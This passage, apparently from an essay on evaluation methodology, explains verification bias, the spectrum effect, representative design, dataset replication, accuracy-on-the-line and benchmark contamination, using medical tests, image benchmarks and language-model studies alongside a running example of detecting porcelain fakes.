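Doctors have the same problem when they evaluate a test for a disease. They may need a biopsy to find out whether a patient has cancer, but they mostly biopsy patients whose test results looked abnormal. *Verification bias* is the error that arises when researchers check the true status of only some cases and those cases are not typical. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had unrecognized verification bias.

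Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans, so the biopsy data leave out most of the cancers that the scan missed. If the researchers use only the patients who had biopsies, the scan appears to catch 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%, and to clear only 35 of 60 healthy patients, a specificity of 58%.

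The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, estimates how many of the patients without biopsies have cancer. Two thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, so the researchers assume the same rate for all 100 patients with abnormal scans, which gives about 67 cancers. One in eight biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, which gives 50 cancers among the 400 patients with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 91%. The scan was therefore poor at finding cancer and good at clearing healthy people, although the uncorrected figures had suggested the reverse.

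This correction can be very imprecise because it may depend on a few missed cases. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. With one it would have been 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which only 10% had the definitive test. The true AUROC was 75, but the middle 95% of the corrected estimates ran from about 58 to 86. A study of only 100 people would have been about as precise if all of them had had the definitive test.

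The correction also assumes that patients with the same scan result are equally likely to have cancer whether or not they had a biopsy. Researchers can relax this assumption a little by comparing patients who also match on other recorded facts, such as their symptoms. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* gives the formal condition, which is that the disease may affect the decision to check a patient only through the test result and the other recorded information. When this condition holds, statisticians call the unchecked results "missing at random". The method is still a standard comparison for newer ones, and Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, make the same assumption for the methods they propose. One of their data sets comes from a breast cancer study in which 90%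 of the 900 patients had no biopsy.

### Why unexposed fakes break the assumption

A curator may send a vase to the laboratory because it feels too light, and never record why. Skilled forgers get the weight right, so whether a curator sends a piece for testing depends on how good a fake it is, and this dependence doesn't appear in any record.

Suppose a collection contains the 1,000 fakes above and 1,000 genuine pieces. The laboratory has checked the 600 exposed fakes and 600 of the genuine pieces. The detector flags 10% of the genuine pieces in both the checked and unchecked groups.

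| Pieces | Fakes among flagged pieces | Fakes among passed pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | 540 of 600 (90%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| Unchecked | 120 of 160 (75%) | 280 of 640 (44%) |

The museum knows only the first row and the total numbers of flagged and passed pieces. The Begg and Greenes method applies the first row's percentages to all 760 flagged pieces and all 1,240 passed pieces, which gives 684 and 124 fakes. The corrected catch rate is therefore 684 out of 808, or about 85%. This is closer to the true 66% than the original 90% was, but it is still far too high because the method assumes that 10% of the unchecked pieces that the detector passed are fake, when the real share is 44%.

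If the museum sent 50 of those 640 pieces, chosen at random, to the laboratory, it would probably find about 22 fakes instead of 5 and learn that the correction had failed. When police raid a workshop, its sales records may also identify fakes that no specialist ever doubted, and a tester can score the detector on those separately. Neither source would reveal a fake that the laboratory can't recognize and the forger never recorded.

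### The spectrum effect

Even if researchers check every case in a study, they may have chosen cases that are too clear-cut. In 1978 the physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein pointed out that a study can misrepresent how a test performs in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Researchers first called this "spectrum bias". In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016), Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin prefer "spectrum effect", because the test really performs differently in different groups. Likewise, a detector's 90% score can be correct for exposed fakes, but it is a mistake to apply it to all fakes.

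The effect arises because many diseases are a matter of degree and every test has some error. For instance, doctors diagnose diabetes when fasting blood glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L. A small measurement error will not change the diagnosis of someone whose true level is 12, but it easily can for someone at 6.9 or 7.1. The test's accuracy therefore depends on how many of the people tested are close to the cutoff.

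Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a test in two populations, in each of which 20% of people had the disease. In the first, people's true values formed a single continuous spread, with many near the threshold, and the test had 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In the second, the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, and the test had 98% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

Researchers can unintentionally choose test cases that are unusually easy to tell apart. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a pregnancy test tried out at an antenatal clinic. Nearly everyone there is either definitely pregnant or a friend or relative who is very unlikely to be, so the test looks more accurate than it would in the wider community, which includes women in the first days of pregnancy. A test of whether someone can recognize genuine Yuan jars would inflate scores in the same way if it included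 only market-stall souvenirs and a museum's finest jars.

Selection in studies of police drug checks more closely resembles the selection of exposed fakes. In the United States, specially trained officers assess whether a driver is under the influence of drugs. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* examines the early studies that supported this practice. In one, other officers had already identified the drivers as impaired and arrested them, and the researchers then included only drivers whose impairment was apparent on a brief examination. The review calls this "forensic spectrum bias". A laboratory study found that, for every drug it gave at different doses, officers were less accurate at spotting people who had taken the lower dose.

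### How much medical tests vary

Researchers have measured how much sensitivity and specificity vary in practice, mostly by comparing studies with different disease prevalence. Prevalence alone changes neither measure, but it can serve as a rough sign of the mix of patients, because a clinic where half the patients have a disease usually sees different kinds of patients from one where 5% do.

A 2013 reanalysis, which Usher-Smith and colleagues cite, covered 416 studies from 23 meta-analyses, each of which pooled at least 10 studies of one test. Sensitivity or specificity differed by 0 to 40 percentage points between the lowest and highest prevalence in a meta-analysis. Sensitivity or specificity had a statistically significant association with prevalence in 8 of the 23 meta-analyses. Specificity tended to be lower where prevalence was higher, but sensitivity showed no consistent trend.

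One of the largest shifts was in a type of CT scan for blood clots in the lungs. As prevalence rose from 25% to 82%, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58%. A doctor who applied figures from a study at one end of this range to patients at the other end would be badly misled, even after adjusting for prevalence in the usual way.

A much larger analysis in 2023 covered 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. The researchers divided the studies in each meta-analysis into four groups by prevalence and compared accuracy across the groups, adjusting for the type of disease and test, the setting and the risk of bias. The odds that a test would detect a true case were 1.47 times as high in the highest-prevalence group as in the lowest, and the odds that it would correctly clear a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. At these ratios, a test with 80% sensitivity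 and 90% specificity at low prevalence would have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity at high prevalence. The 552 meta-analyses came from 92 systematic reviews, only 14 of which explicitly discussed the spectrum of patients as a possible influence on accuracy.

Given this average trend, one might expect a test's sensitivity to fall and its specificity to rise when it moves from hospitals to family doctors. Patients whom a doctor refers to a specialist tend to have more developed symptoms, which should raise sensitivity in hospitals. Referred patients without the disease also look more like those who have it, which should lower specificity there.

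Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, used 156 studies from nine reviews to compare 13 tests in patients with and without a referral. None of the tests showed the expected pattern of lower sensitivity and higher specificity in patients without a referral. Seven showed the opposite, two did better on both measures in these patients, and four did worse on both. Sensitivity ranged from 30 percentage points higher in patients without a referral, for a symptom of whooping cough, to 22 points lower, for ultrasound in sinusitis.

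Vijfschagt and colleagues suggest several reasons. A family doctor who fears missing a cancer may call a doubtful mole suspicious, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. A sinus infection may be milder before referral, and the person doing the ultrasound may have less experience. The studies reported too little to separate these causes. Some comparisons rested on only a few studies, so individual figures are uncertain. Still, the results do not support a standard discount that the museum could apply to a score from exposed fakes.

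A better approach is to vary the selection deliberately. *Evidence base of clinical diagnosis* (2002) argues that the more a test's study populations vary, the more researchers can learn about how it will perform elsewhere. The museum could look for Yuan fakes that were exposed in different ways, such as by laboratory dating, customs seizures and forgers' confessions. If the detector caught 90% of each group, the museum would have some reason to think that how a fake was exposed mattered little. If it caught 90% of the seized fakes but only 50% of those exposed by confession, the museum would know that its original score was too high.

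### Selection by checkability in AI tests

Builders of AI benchmarks need items they can score. If several people label each photograph, the builder may keep only the photographs whose labels agree. If a program does the marking, each question needs an answer the program can check, such as a number or a multiple-choice option. A benchmark marked this way can include a question about which court decided a case, but not one about whether a letter would reassure a nervous client.

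Dropping the items on which labellers disagree removes borderline cases, so the score is subject to the spectrum effect. Requiring an answer that a program can check removes whole kinds of task, which leaves a coverage gap that reweighting the remaining items can't fix. The score could overstate or understate performance on the removed tasks, because checkable tasks aren't necessarily easier. For most people, an Olympiad problem with a numerical answer is much harder than writing a polite letter.

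The same selection affects methods for training AI systems. Developers want models to answer truthfully on tasks too hard for people to check. One approach, *easy-to-hard generalization*, trains a model on easy tasks with known answers, hoping it will also do well on hard ones. Another, *unsupervised elicitation*, uses no known answers and looks for something like a consistent division between true and false in the model's responses or internal activity. Researchers had found that both approaches improve accuracy on a wide range of tasks.

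*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that the data in those studies were too convenient. The data sets often contained no feature that stood out more to the model than truth, had equal numbers of true and false training examples, and included only questions with a well-defined answer. The paper tests a range of methods on new data sets that each lack one of these properties, using Llama 3.1 models. These models date from 2024, so the results are better evidence about the methods than about what today's models can do.

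The team took school-level maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a character as a distraction, who agreed with one of the two solutions at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When one solution had extra punctuation instead, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and a change of tense made even less difference. Canavan and colleagues think the character's opinion lowered accuracy more because it stood out more to the model.

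A second data set contained comments by politicians and other public figures, labelled for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the team asked for factual accuracy, almost every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. A user without labels might have believed that the method was detecting falsehoods when it was mostly detecting political leaning.

Imbalanced training data hurt performance on a task where the model had to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. In practice, nearly all the available examples would be safe. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only easy-to-hard training exceeded an AUROC of 75. That method learned from a separate set of simple statements, so the imbalance could not affect it. It reached 87 with the larger Llama model but only 67 with the smaller one. On the maths problems, however, two of the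 unsupervised methods did as well or better when every training example was wrong.

To test the methods on questions without a definite answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed political opinions in with the maths problems. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions, but every easy-to-hard and unsupervised method was about as confident on both. They acknowledge that this mixture is unrealistic. They also tried combining the two approaches and pooling many predictors, which helped in some cases but not reliably.

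Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures only because they knew the answers to the maths problems and which commands were malicious. Nobody would have such labels for a task beyond human ability, and they warn that a method could then fail without anyone noticing. Their realistic data sets can show that a method is fragile, but a method that passed them might still fail on tasks that no one can check.

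### Representative design

In the 1940s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed a general remedy for this kind of selection. He observed that psychologists carefully sampled the people in their experiments but gave little thought to how they chose the situations in which they tested them. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956), he called this a double standard. He argued that researchers who want to draw conclusions about situations outside the laboratory should sample situations as carefully as they sample people, an approach he called *representative design*.

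He found examples in research on whether people can judge intelligence from appearance. In one study, 323 judges watched films of only 15 students. In another case, a crowd tried to tell a railroad president from a criminal as both sat on a stage, so the sample of people being judged was two, however large the crowd.

Brunswik's own experiment had 25 judges and 46 photographs. He measured how closely the judges' ratings of intelligence followed their ratings of another trait, and calculated the chance error for both photographs and judges. The correlation was about 0.6 either way, but its standard error was 0.09 for the choice of photographs and 0.04 for the choice of judges. Adding judges would not have reduced the larger error. Likewise, running 50 more AI systems on the same 100 Yuan fakes would reveal little about other fakes.

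*The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes a study by Brunswik of how well people judge size. An experimenter followed a student through her daily routine over four weeks, stopping her at random moments to ask her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. The experimenter then measured the object. This gave a sample of 180 situations from the student's life, whereas a typical laboratory study would have used shapes that the researcher found convenient.

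Critics objected that such research is slow, expensive and hard to control. Brunswik agreed that it was a "formidable task". He replied, in a passage Hoffrage and Hertwig quote, that his sample of situations might not represent life perfectly but was still more representative than any laboratory design could be. He also accepted hybrid designs, which combine sampled situations with some deliberate control.

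His student Kenneth Hammond developed an easier version, in which researchers build test cases that preserve the statistical properties of real ones. In one study, 21 highway engineers judged the safety of 40 real highways from features such as lane width, which the researchers took from official records and videotapes. The engineers worked in a laboratory, but the features occurred together as they do on real roads. Dhami and colleagues add that computers and film have made it easier to capture and reproduce real environments.

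A harder objection to answer is that a researcher must define a population before drawing a representative sample from it. Brunswik conceded that his size study had no precisely defined population of situations, and Dhami and colleagues say that this problem remains unresolved. The museum, for example, can list the pieces in its collection but not those that dealers will offer it next year.

For the present collection, the museum could choose pieces at random and send them to the laboratory. But if 5% of the collection is fake, a random sample of 200 pieces would include only about 10 fakes, too few to estimate the catch rate precisely.

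A hybrid design would use the laboratory better. The museum could run the detector on everything, then send half of the flagged pieces and one in 20 of the passed pieces to the laboratory, choosing at random within each group. Whether a piece is checked would then depend only on the detector's verdict and chance, so the assumption behind the Begg and Greenes correction would hold. The estimate might still be imprecise if the laboratory found only two or three fakes among the passed pieces, and the museum would then have to check more of them.

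## Whether levels or only rankings carry over to new test sets

A claim that a detector will catch 86% of Ming fakes is about its *level*, the score itself, while a claim that it will catch more of them than its rival is about its *ranking* among other systems. A museum deciding whether to use a detector at all needs the level, but the ranking may be enough if the museum has already decided to buy one and is comparing products.

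A ranking can carry over to a new test set even when the levels do not. Suppose three detectors wrongly flag genuine pieces equally often and differ only in the fakes they catch. As before, 80% of Yuan fakes and 30% of Ming fakes are crude.

| Detector | Crude fakes caught | Skilled fakes caught | All Yuan fakes caught | All Ming fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 86% | 63.5% |
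| B | 90% | 30% | 78% | 48% |
| C | 78% | 68% | 76% | 71% |

A and B both lose more than 20 points, but A is better at both kinds of fake, so it stays ahead of B whatever the proportions. C comes last on Yuan fakes and first on Ming fakes because its strengths are different. The museum couldn't predict this from the three Yuan totals.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

By 2019, researchers had spent most of a decade tuning image-recognition models against the same ImageNet test photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure. They collected photographs that had been uploaded to the same website, Flickr, at about the same time as the originals, and hired workers on the same crowdsourcing platform to check the labels. The new set had 10,000 photographs in the same 1,000 categories.

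Every model scored lower on the new photographs, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The order hardly changed. The model that had been fourth rose to first and the original leader dropped to third, but the two now had the same score to one decimal place. A straight line summarized the results well:

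new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

By this formula, a model that scored 80% on the old photographs would score about 69% on the new ones. CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, showed the same pattern, with drops of 3 to 15 points.

### Why the scores fell

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations. Chance could account for only about 1 point in a set of 10,000 photographs. Another possibility was overuse of the old test, since developers try many versions of a model and keep the ones that do best, which may suit those particular photographs. Later models had been through more rounds of this, so if overuse were the main cause, their gains on the old test should have shrunk on the new one. Instead, each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with 1.7. The team acknowledges that this comparison would not detect overuse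 that affected every model's score by the same amount.

That left differences between the two populations of photographs, which the team suspected came from small changes in how workers had checked them. For each photograph, they recorded a *selection frequency*, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the named object. They then used different rules to build three test sets from the same pool.

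| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old test |
|---|---|---|
| Match the selection frequencies of the old test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Accept any photograph with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the photographs with the highest frequencies | 93% | +2.1 points |

The team removed wrongly labelled photographs from all three sets, yet their average scores differ by about 14 points. The main result, a drop of 11 to 14 points, comes from the first set. The photographs in the rebuilt CIFAR-10 set were harder for the models but not noticeably harder for people.

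Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. The 2019 team had estimated most selection frequencies from about ten workers per photograph, so the estimates were noisy. Suppose eight of ten workers select a photograph. If it came from the unfiltered Flickr pool, where many photographs fit their label poorly, its true frequency is probably lower than 80%. A photograph from the old test had already passed one round of checking, so the same estimate is less likely to be too high. Matching photographs by these estimates therefore pairs harder new photographs with easier old ones.

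When Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 workers, the old ones averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. In the original readings, the new ones were slightly ahead, at 73% against 71%. After correcting for the noise, the researchers attributed 8.1 of the 11.7 points of average loss to this flaw and left 3.6 points (±1.5) unexplained. Other differences between the photographs, overuse of the old test or further noise might account for the rest.

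The correction also reduced the slope of the line from 1.13 to 1.01 (± 0.09), so there is no clear evidence that gains grew on the new test. They did not shrink either, although overuse of the old test would be expected to shrink them. The reanalysis supports the view that data collection caused most of the drop, and it identifies the step responsible.

A museum could make the same mistake by matching Ming fakes to Yuan fakes on a specialist's quick rating of workmanship. If the specialist misjudges one fake in ten, about 3% of the Yuan fakes rated "crude" are really skilled, compared with about 21% of the Ming fakes given that rating. A detector would then do worse on the "matched" Ming fakes even if dynasty itself had no effect on its accuracy.

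Deliberately changing how images are collected also has a large effect. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt describe a version of ImageNet whose photographs were chosen by caption alone. Models trained on the original ImageNet did significantly worse on this version. The two researchers propose that this happened because ImageNet's builders looked at the photographs when selecting them, which favoured stereotypical examples of each category.

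### Rankings on a deliberately different dataset

A rebuilt test set is designed to resemble the old one, so it can't show whether rankings would hold under a larger change. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately unlike it. Its 1,000 categories don't appear in ImageNet, and a program chose the images by comparing web captions with dictionary definitions, so many labels are wrong. A model trained to tell which of the two datasets an image came from was right 97% of the time.

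Salaudeen and Hardt took nine model designs from AlexNet onwards and trained each from scratch on the new dataset. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order on both. Their improvements over AlexNet were also nearly proportional on the two datasets, with a correlation of 0.99.

This result concerns designs rather than finished systems. Each design was trained on the new categories before the test, as if the museum had asked every supplier to retrain its detector on Ming porcelain, so the result gives little support for ranking detectors trained only on Yuan pieces. The nine designs were also milestones from about a decade of research, and large differences in quality are easier to reproduce than small ones.

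Other experiments with retrained models had less encouraging results. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) reports on 500 randomly chosen designs trained from scratch on several datasets. Designs that did well on ImageNet also did well on a dataset of insects, but on one called Powerline the relation was reversed. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) used images collected for practical purposes. On most of these datasets, an extra 10 points on ImageNet came with less than half a point of improvement. The two exceptions were photographs from wildlife cameras, with about 1 point, and images of human proteins, with about 3.

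When gains are that small, a ranking might still hold on average, but it would give a buyer little reason to pay more for the top-ranked model. *LOVM* (2023) adds that a ranking by ImageNet score is the same for every target dataset, so it misses changes in order between datasets. Those changes were larger for tasks other than classifying ordinary photographs.

### Accuracy on the line

The rebuilt ImageNet results fell along a line, and Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, investigated how common such lines are. They trained more than 3,000 models, tested each on a source population and a target population, and plotted source accuracy on the horizontal axis against target accuracy on the vertical. The points usually lay close to a straight line, but below the diagonal, which marks equal accuracy on both populations.

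The table gives some of the results. R² is the share of the variation in target scores that the line accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Source and target | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet and the rebuilt test set of 2019 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images and images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs and photographs from other cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
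| The same wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

For several of these pairs, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. On CIFAR-10, even much older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding similar ones, fell on the same line as modern networks.

The lines are straightest on a *probit* scale, which replaces each percentage with a position on the normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. With Φ⁻¹ for this conversion, the line is:

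Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + v

Suppose u is 1 and v is −0.6 for Yuan and Ming fakes. A detector that catches 98% of Yuan fakes would catch about 93% of Ming fakes. One that catches 86% would fall to about 68%, and one that catches 78% would fall to about 57%. The shift is the same for all three on the probit scale, but the strongest detector loses 5 percentage points and the weakest loses 21.

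Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each system j has a skill s, each image has a difficulty τ, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ). If difficulty follows a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ², the system's average accuracy is:

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, this is a linear function of skill for any test set, so accuracies on two test sets are linear functions of each other. If the new set is harder on average but equally varied, the slope u is 1 and v is negative. The team presents this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It requires the same images to be hard for every system, which isn't true of detectors A and C in the table above, or of the visual detectors and general-purpose models that missed different fakes in WildAIGC-Bench.

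If systems' source and target scores fall on a line, a tester can predict a new system's target accuracy from its source score. Suppose another museum had tested a dozen detectors on both Yuan and proven Ming fakes and found such a line. Our museum could then estimate a thirteenth detector's Ming score from its Yuan score without owning any proven Ming fakes. But somebody has to label target items to draw the line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) tries to reduce the need for labels by measuring how often pairs of models agree on target items, which doesn't require the right answers.

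The thirteenth detector must also resemble the others. On the wildlife photographs, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so using one group's line to predict the other group's results would have been inaccurate.

For some shifts, no line usefully predicts models' accuracy on the new test set from their accuracy on the original one. Miller and colleagues trained models to recognize tumours in images of tissue and tested them on tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data, where the staining and imaging differed. Among models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. The new hospital would have learned almost nothing about which model would work there by choosing the one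 with the highest accuracy at the original hospitals.

### Test sets that leave misleading cues in place

A model can raise its source score by relying more on a cue that misleads it on the target set. If models often did this, better source scores should sometimes go with worse target scores. Some researchers read the linear relation between source and target scores as evidence that such reliance is rare. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the cues still work in many target sets.

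Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after they diagnose the condition. If patients at a second hospital had also been treated before their X-rays, the tubes would still be a useful cue, and the models that relied on them most might rank first at both hospitals. Those models would do worst on untreated patients, whom a diagnostic tool is supposed to help.

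Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) derived the conditions under which a change of population exposes reliance on such cues, and showed that the line disappears when those conditions hold. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one of these conditions, that the cue's relation to the right answer must reverse in the target or become weak enough. Salaudeen and colleagues also examined widely used target sets and found that most still produced a line, so they conclude that these sets can't test whether a model resists misleading cues. *Spawrious* (2023) makes a similar point about the satellite images in the table above, whose test set covers different years but doesn't reverse the cues in the training data.

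In Coloured MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, colour indicates the right answer 90% and 80% of the time in two populations, and the wrong answer 90% of the time in a third. A model that used only colour would score 90%, 80% and 10%. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard training methods kept high accuracy on the first two populations and did poorly on the third. When the researchers added another population in which colour was misleading, the worst result came much closer to the typical one. Testing on more populations like the first two would not have revealed the problem.

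It is still unclear how often cues reverse outside purpose-built datasets. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, found that training methods designed to resist misleading cues helped in artificial experiments but did not reliably beat ordinary training on real benchmarks. They conjecture that the failure may be less pronounced in practice. But if Salaudeen and colleagues are right, real benchmarks are poor evidence for that conjecture, because most of them don't disturb the cues.

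The lines are therefore reasonable evidence about shifts like the ones people have tested, such as new cameras or later years. They are much weaker evidence about a shift that someone has reason to think will reverse what a cue indicates. The museum has such a reason if forgers add reign marks to Yuan fakes, because the detectors that rely most on those marks could rank first on Yuan pieces and last on genuine imperial Ming pieces.

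### Reversals within a target set

Even if a line fits scores on the whole target set, it may not fit scores on every part of it. Suppose a target set has 600 Ming pieces without reign marks and 400 with them. Detector A is right on 90% of the unmarked pieces and 40% of the marked ones, so it gets 700 of 1,000 right. Detector B is right on 70% and 60%, so it gets 660 right. A is more accurate overall, but B would be better for a museum whose pieces are mostly marked, such as one that collects imperial porcelain.

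Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed OODSelect, a method to search for such parts. It uses the results of many models on a target set to look for a subset on which models with higher source accuracy tend to have lower target accuracy. The team found such subsets in several widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the target items.

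A search through thousands of images could find some reversals by chance. The size of the subsets makes that less likely, and the team reports that the images in them share something recognizable. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, the researchers also separated out the items that models most often got wrong, so that they wouldn't mistake images that are merely hard to classify for ones with a misleading cue. The overall line is still a fair summary for users whose items have the same mix as the whole target set, but anyone working mostly with one part of it needs the results for that part.

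Errors in the training data can turn the relation negative across a whole target set. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, studied models trained on data with wrong labels and with *nuisance features*, which have no bearing on the answer. To fit a wrongly labelled example, a model has to distinguish it from similar examples, and it can use nuisance features to do so. This may do little harm in the source, but if those features change in the target, the model can make many more errors there. The team proved a lower bound on the target error in a simple linear model and showed the reversal in artificial and real datasets. Larger training sets did not remove the reversal and sometimes made it worse.

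ImageNot also has many wrong labels, yet its rankings carried over. The two results are compatible because the nine designs were trained and tested on the same population, so the nuisance features could not change between training and testing.

### Prior exposure in language models

A language model's score might also fail to carry over because developers train these models on huge collections of web text, which may include the test questions and their answers. Researchers call this overlap *contamination*. A contaminated model may score lower on new questions, even if they come from the same population as the old ones, because only the old ones were in its training data.

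Contamination is also a bigger threat to rankings than a general change in difficulty. Harder questions usually lower every model's score, but prior exposure helps only the models that had it. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, write the effect as a difference:

Δ(θ) = s_B(θ) − s₀(θ)

Here s_B is the score of model θ on the population the benchmark is drawn from, and s₀ is its score on an ideal population free of earlier exposure. Two models with the same s_B can have different values of Δ, so we may have reason to trust one score more than the other.

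To look for signs of this, Song and colleagues tested models on 100 public multiple-choice questions. In the control condition, one copy of the model passed on each question as fully as possible and another copy answered it. In the other conditions, one or more copies deleted part of the question, reworded it and added irrelevant material before it was answered. Several models gave better answers in these conditions, by differing amounts, even though damaging a question should not improve the answers. The team attributes this to fragments of the question triggering memories of it. That is possible, but several rewritten versions also give a model several chances to work through the problem, so an improvement doesn't prove that the model had seen the question.

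Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, took 100 questions from six of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a public multiple-choice test. They had GPT-4o write two new versions of each question, a paraphrase and an indirect version that described the main people or things instead of naming them. Both versions were supposed to keep the same right answer.

| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
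|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

On the indirect questions, the average score fell by 7 points and the models' order stayed the same. But the gap between Qwen3 and GPT-4o shrank from 24.5 points to 9.4, and Llama's lead over DeepSeek-V3 shrank to one point. With only 100 questions, a repeat could easily reverse a lead that small. On the paraphrases, GPT-4o rose from fourth to second, perhaps because it had written them. DeepSeek-R1's scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the test may have recorded its answers incorrectly. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures are more useful for judging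 the method than for comparing today's models.

Reddy M and Karmakar treat the falls as a sign that models had relied on familiar wording. However, an indirect question also requires the model to work out what the description refers to, so a model that had never seen the original might also do worse. The researchers link the largest falls, 19.8 points each in law and ethics, to how often questions in related subjects appear online. But they used only about 17 questions per subject, and accuracy in mathematics fell by only 5.1 points even though science and technical subjects had the highest overall rate of online matches, at 18.1%.

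They also hid parts of 513 MMLU questions and asked the models to restore them. By their criteria, models showed signs of memory on 72.5% of questions on average. Many of these cases involved one missing word in the question, which a good language model can often guess from context. Reproducing a hidden wrong answer word for word is harder to explain without prior exposure, and the models did this for 14.2% of questions on average.

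Rankings can change when researchers rebuild the test more thoroughly. Reddy M and Karmakar report that scores fell and the order of the models changed on MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU designed to exclude questions that models might have seen. Unequal exposure to the original questions would change the order, but so could new questions that suit some models better than others.

A tester can separate the two causes with a model that finished training before anyone published the old questions. Suppose that model scores 80% on the old questions and 72% on newly written ones. It had seen neither set, so the new questions must be harder for it. A later model that might have seen the old questions scores 88% on them and 74% on the new ones. If the difference in difficulty had the same effect on both models on the probit scale, the later model should have scored about 82% on the old questions. The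 extra 6 points are an estimate of the effect of prior exposure, provided that the two models find the same kinds of question hard. Models trained after the tester publishes the new questions may have seen those as well.

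## General ability and difficulty as grounds for claims across domains

People also draw conclusions across much wider gaps than the one between Yuan and Ming. A museum might notice that one general-purpose AI model beats another at mathematics, programming and science questions, and conclude that it would also be better at spotting Ming fakes. None of those tests contains any porcelain, so the museum can't argue that the items are alike. It has to argue from an ability that the domains share:

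1. Systems that do better in one domain tend to do better in others.
2. This happens because the tests all draw on one general ability.
3. Spotting Ming fakes draws on that ability too.
4. The model with the higher scores elsewhere will therefore probably spot more Ming fakes.

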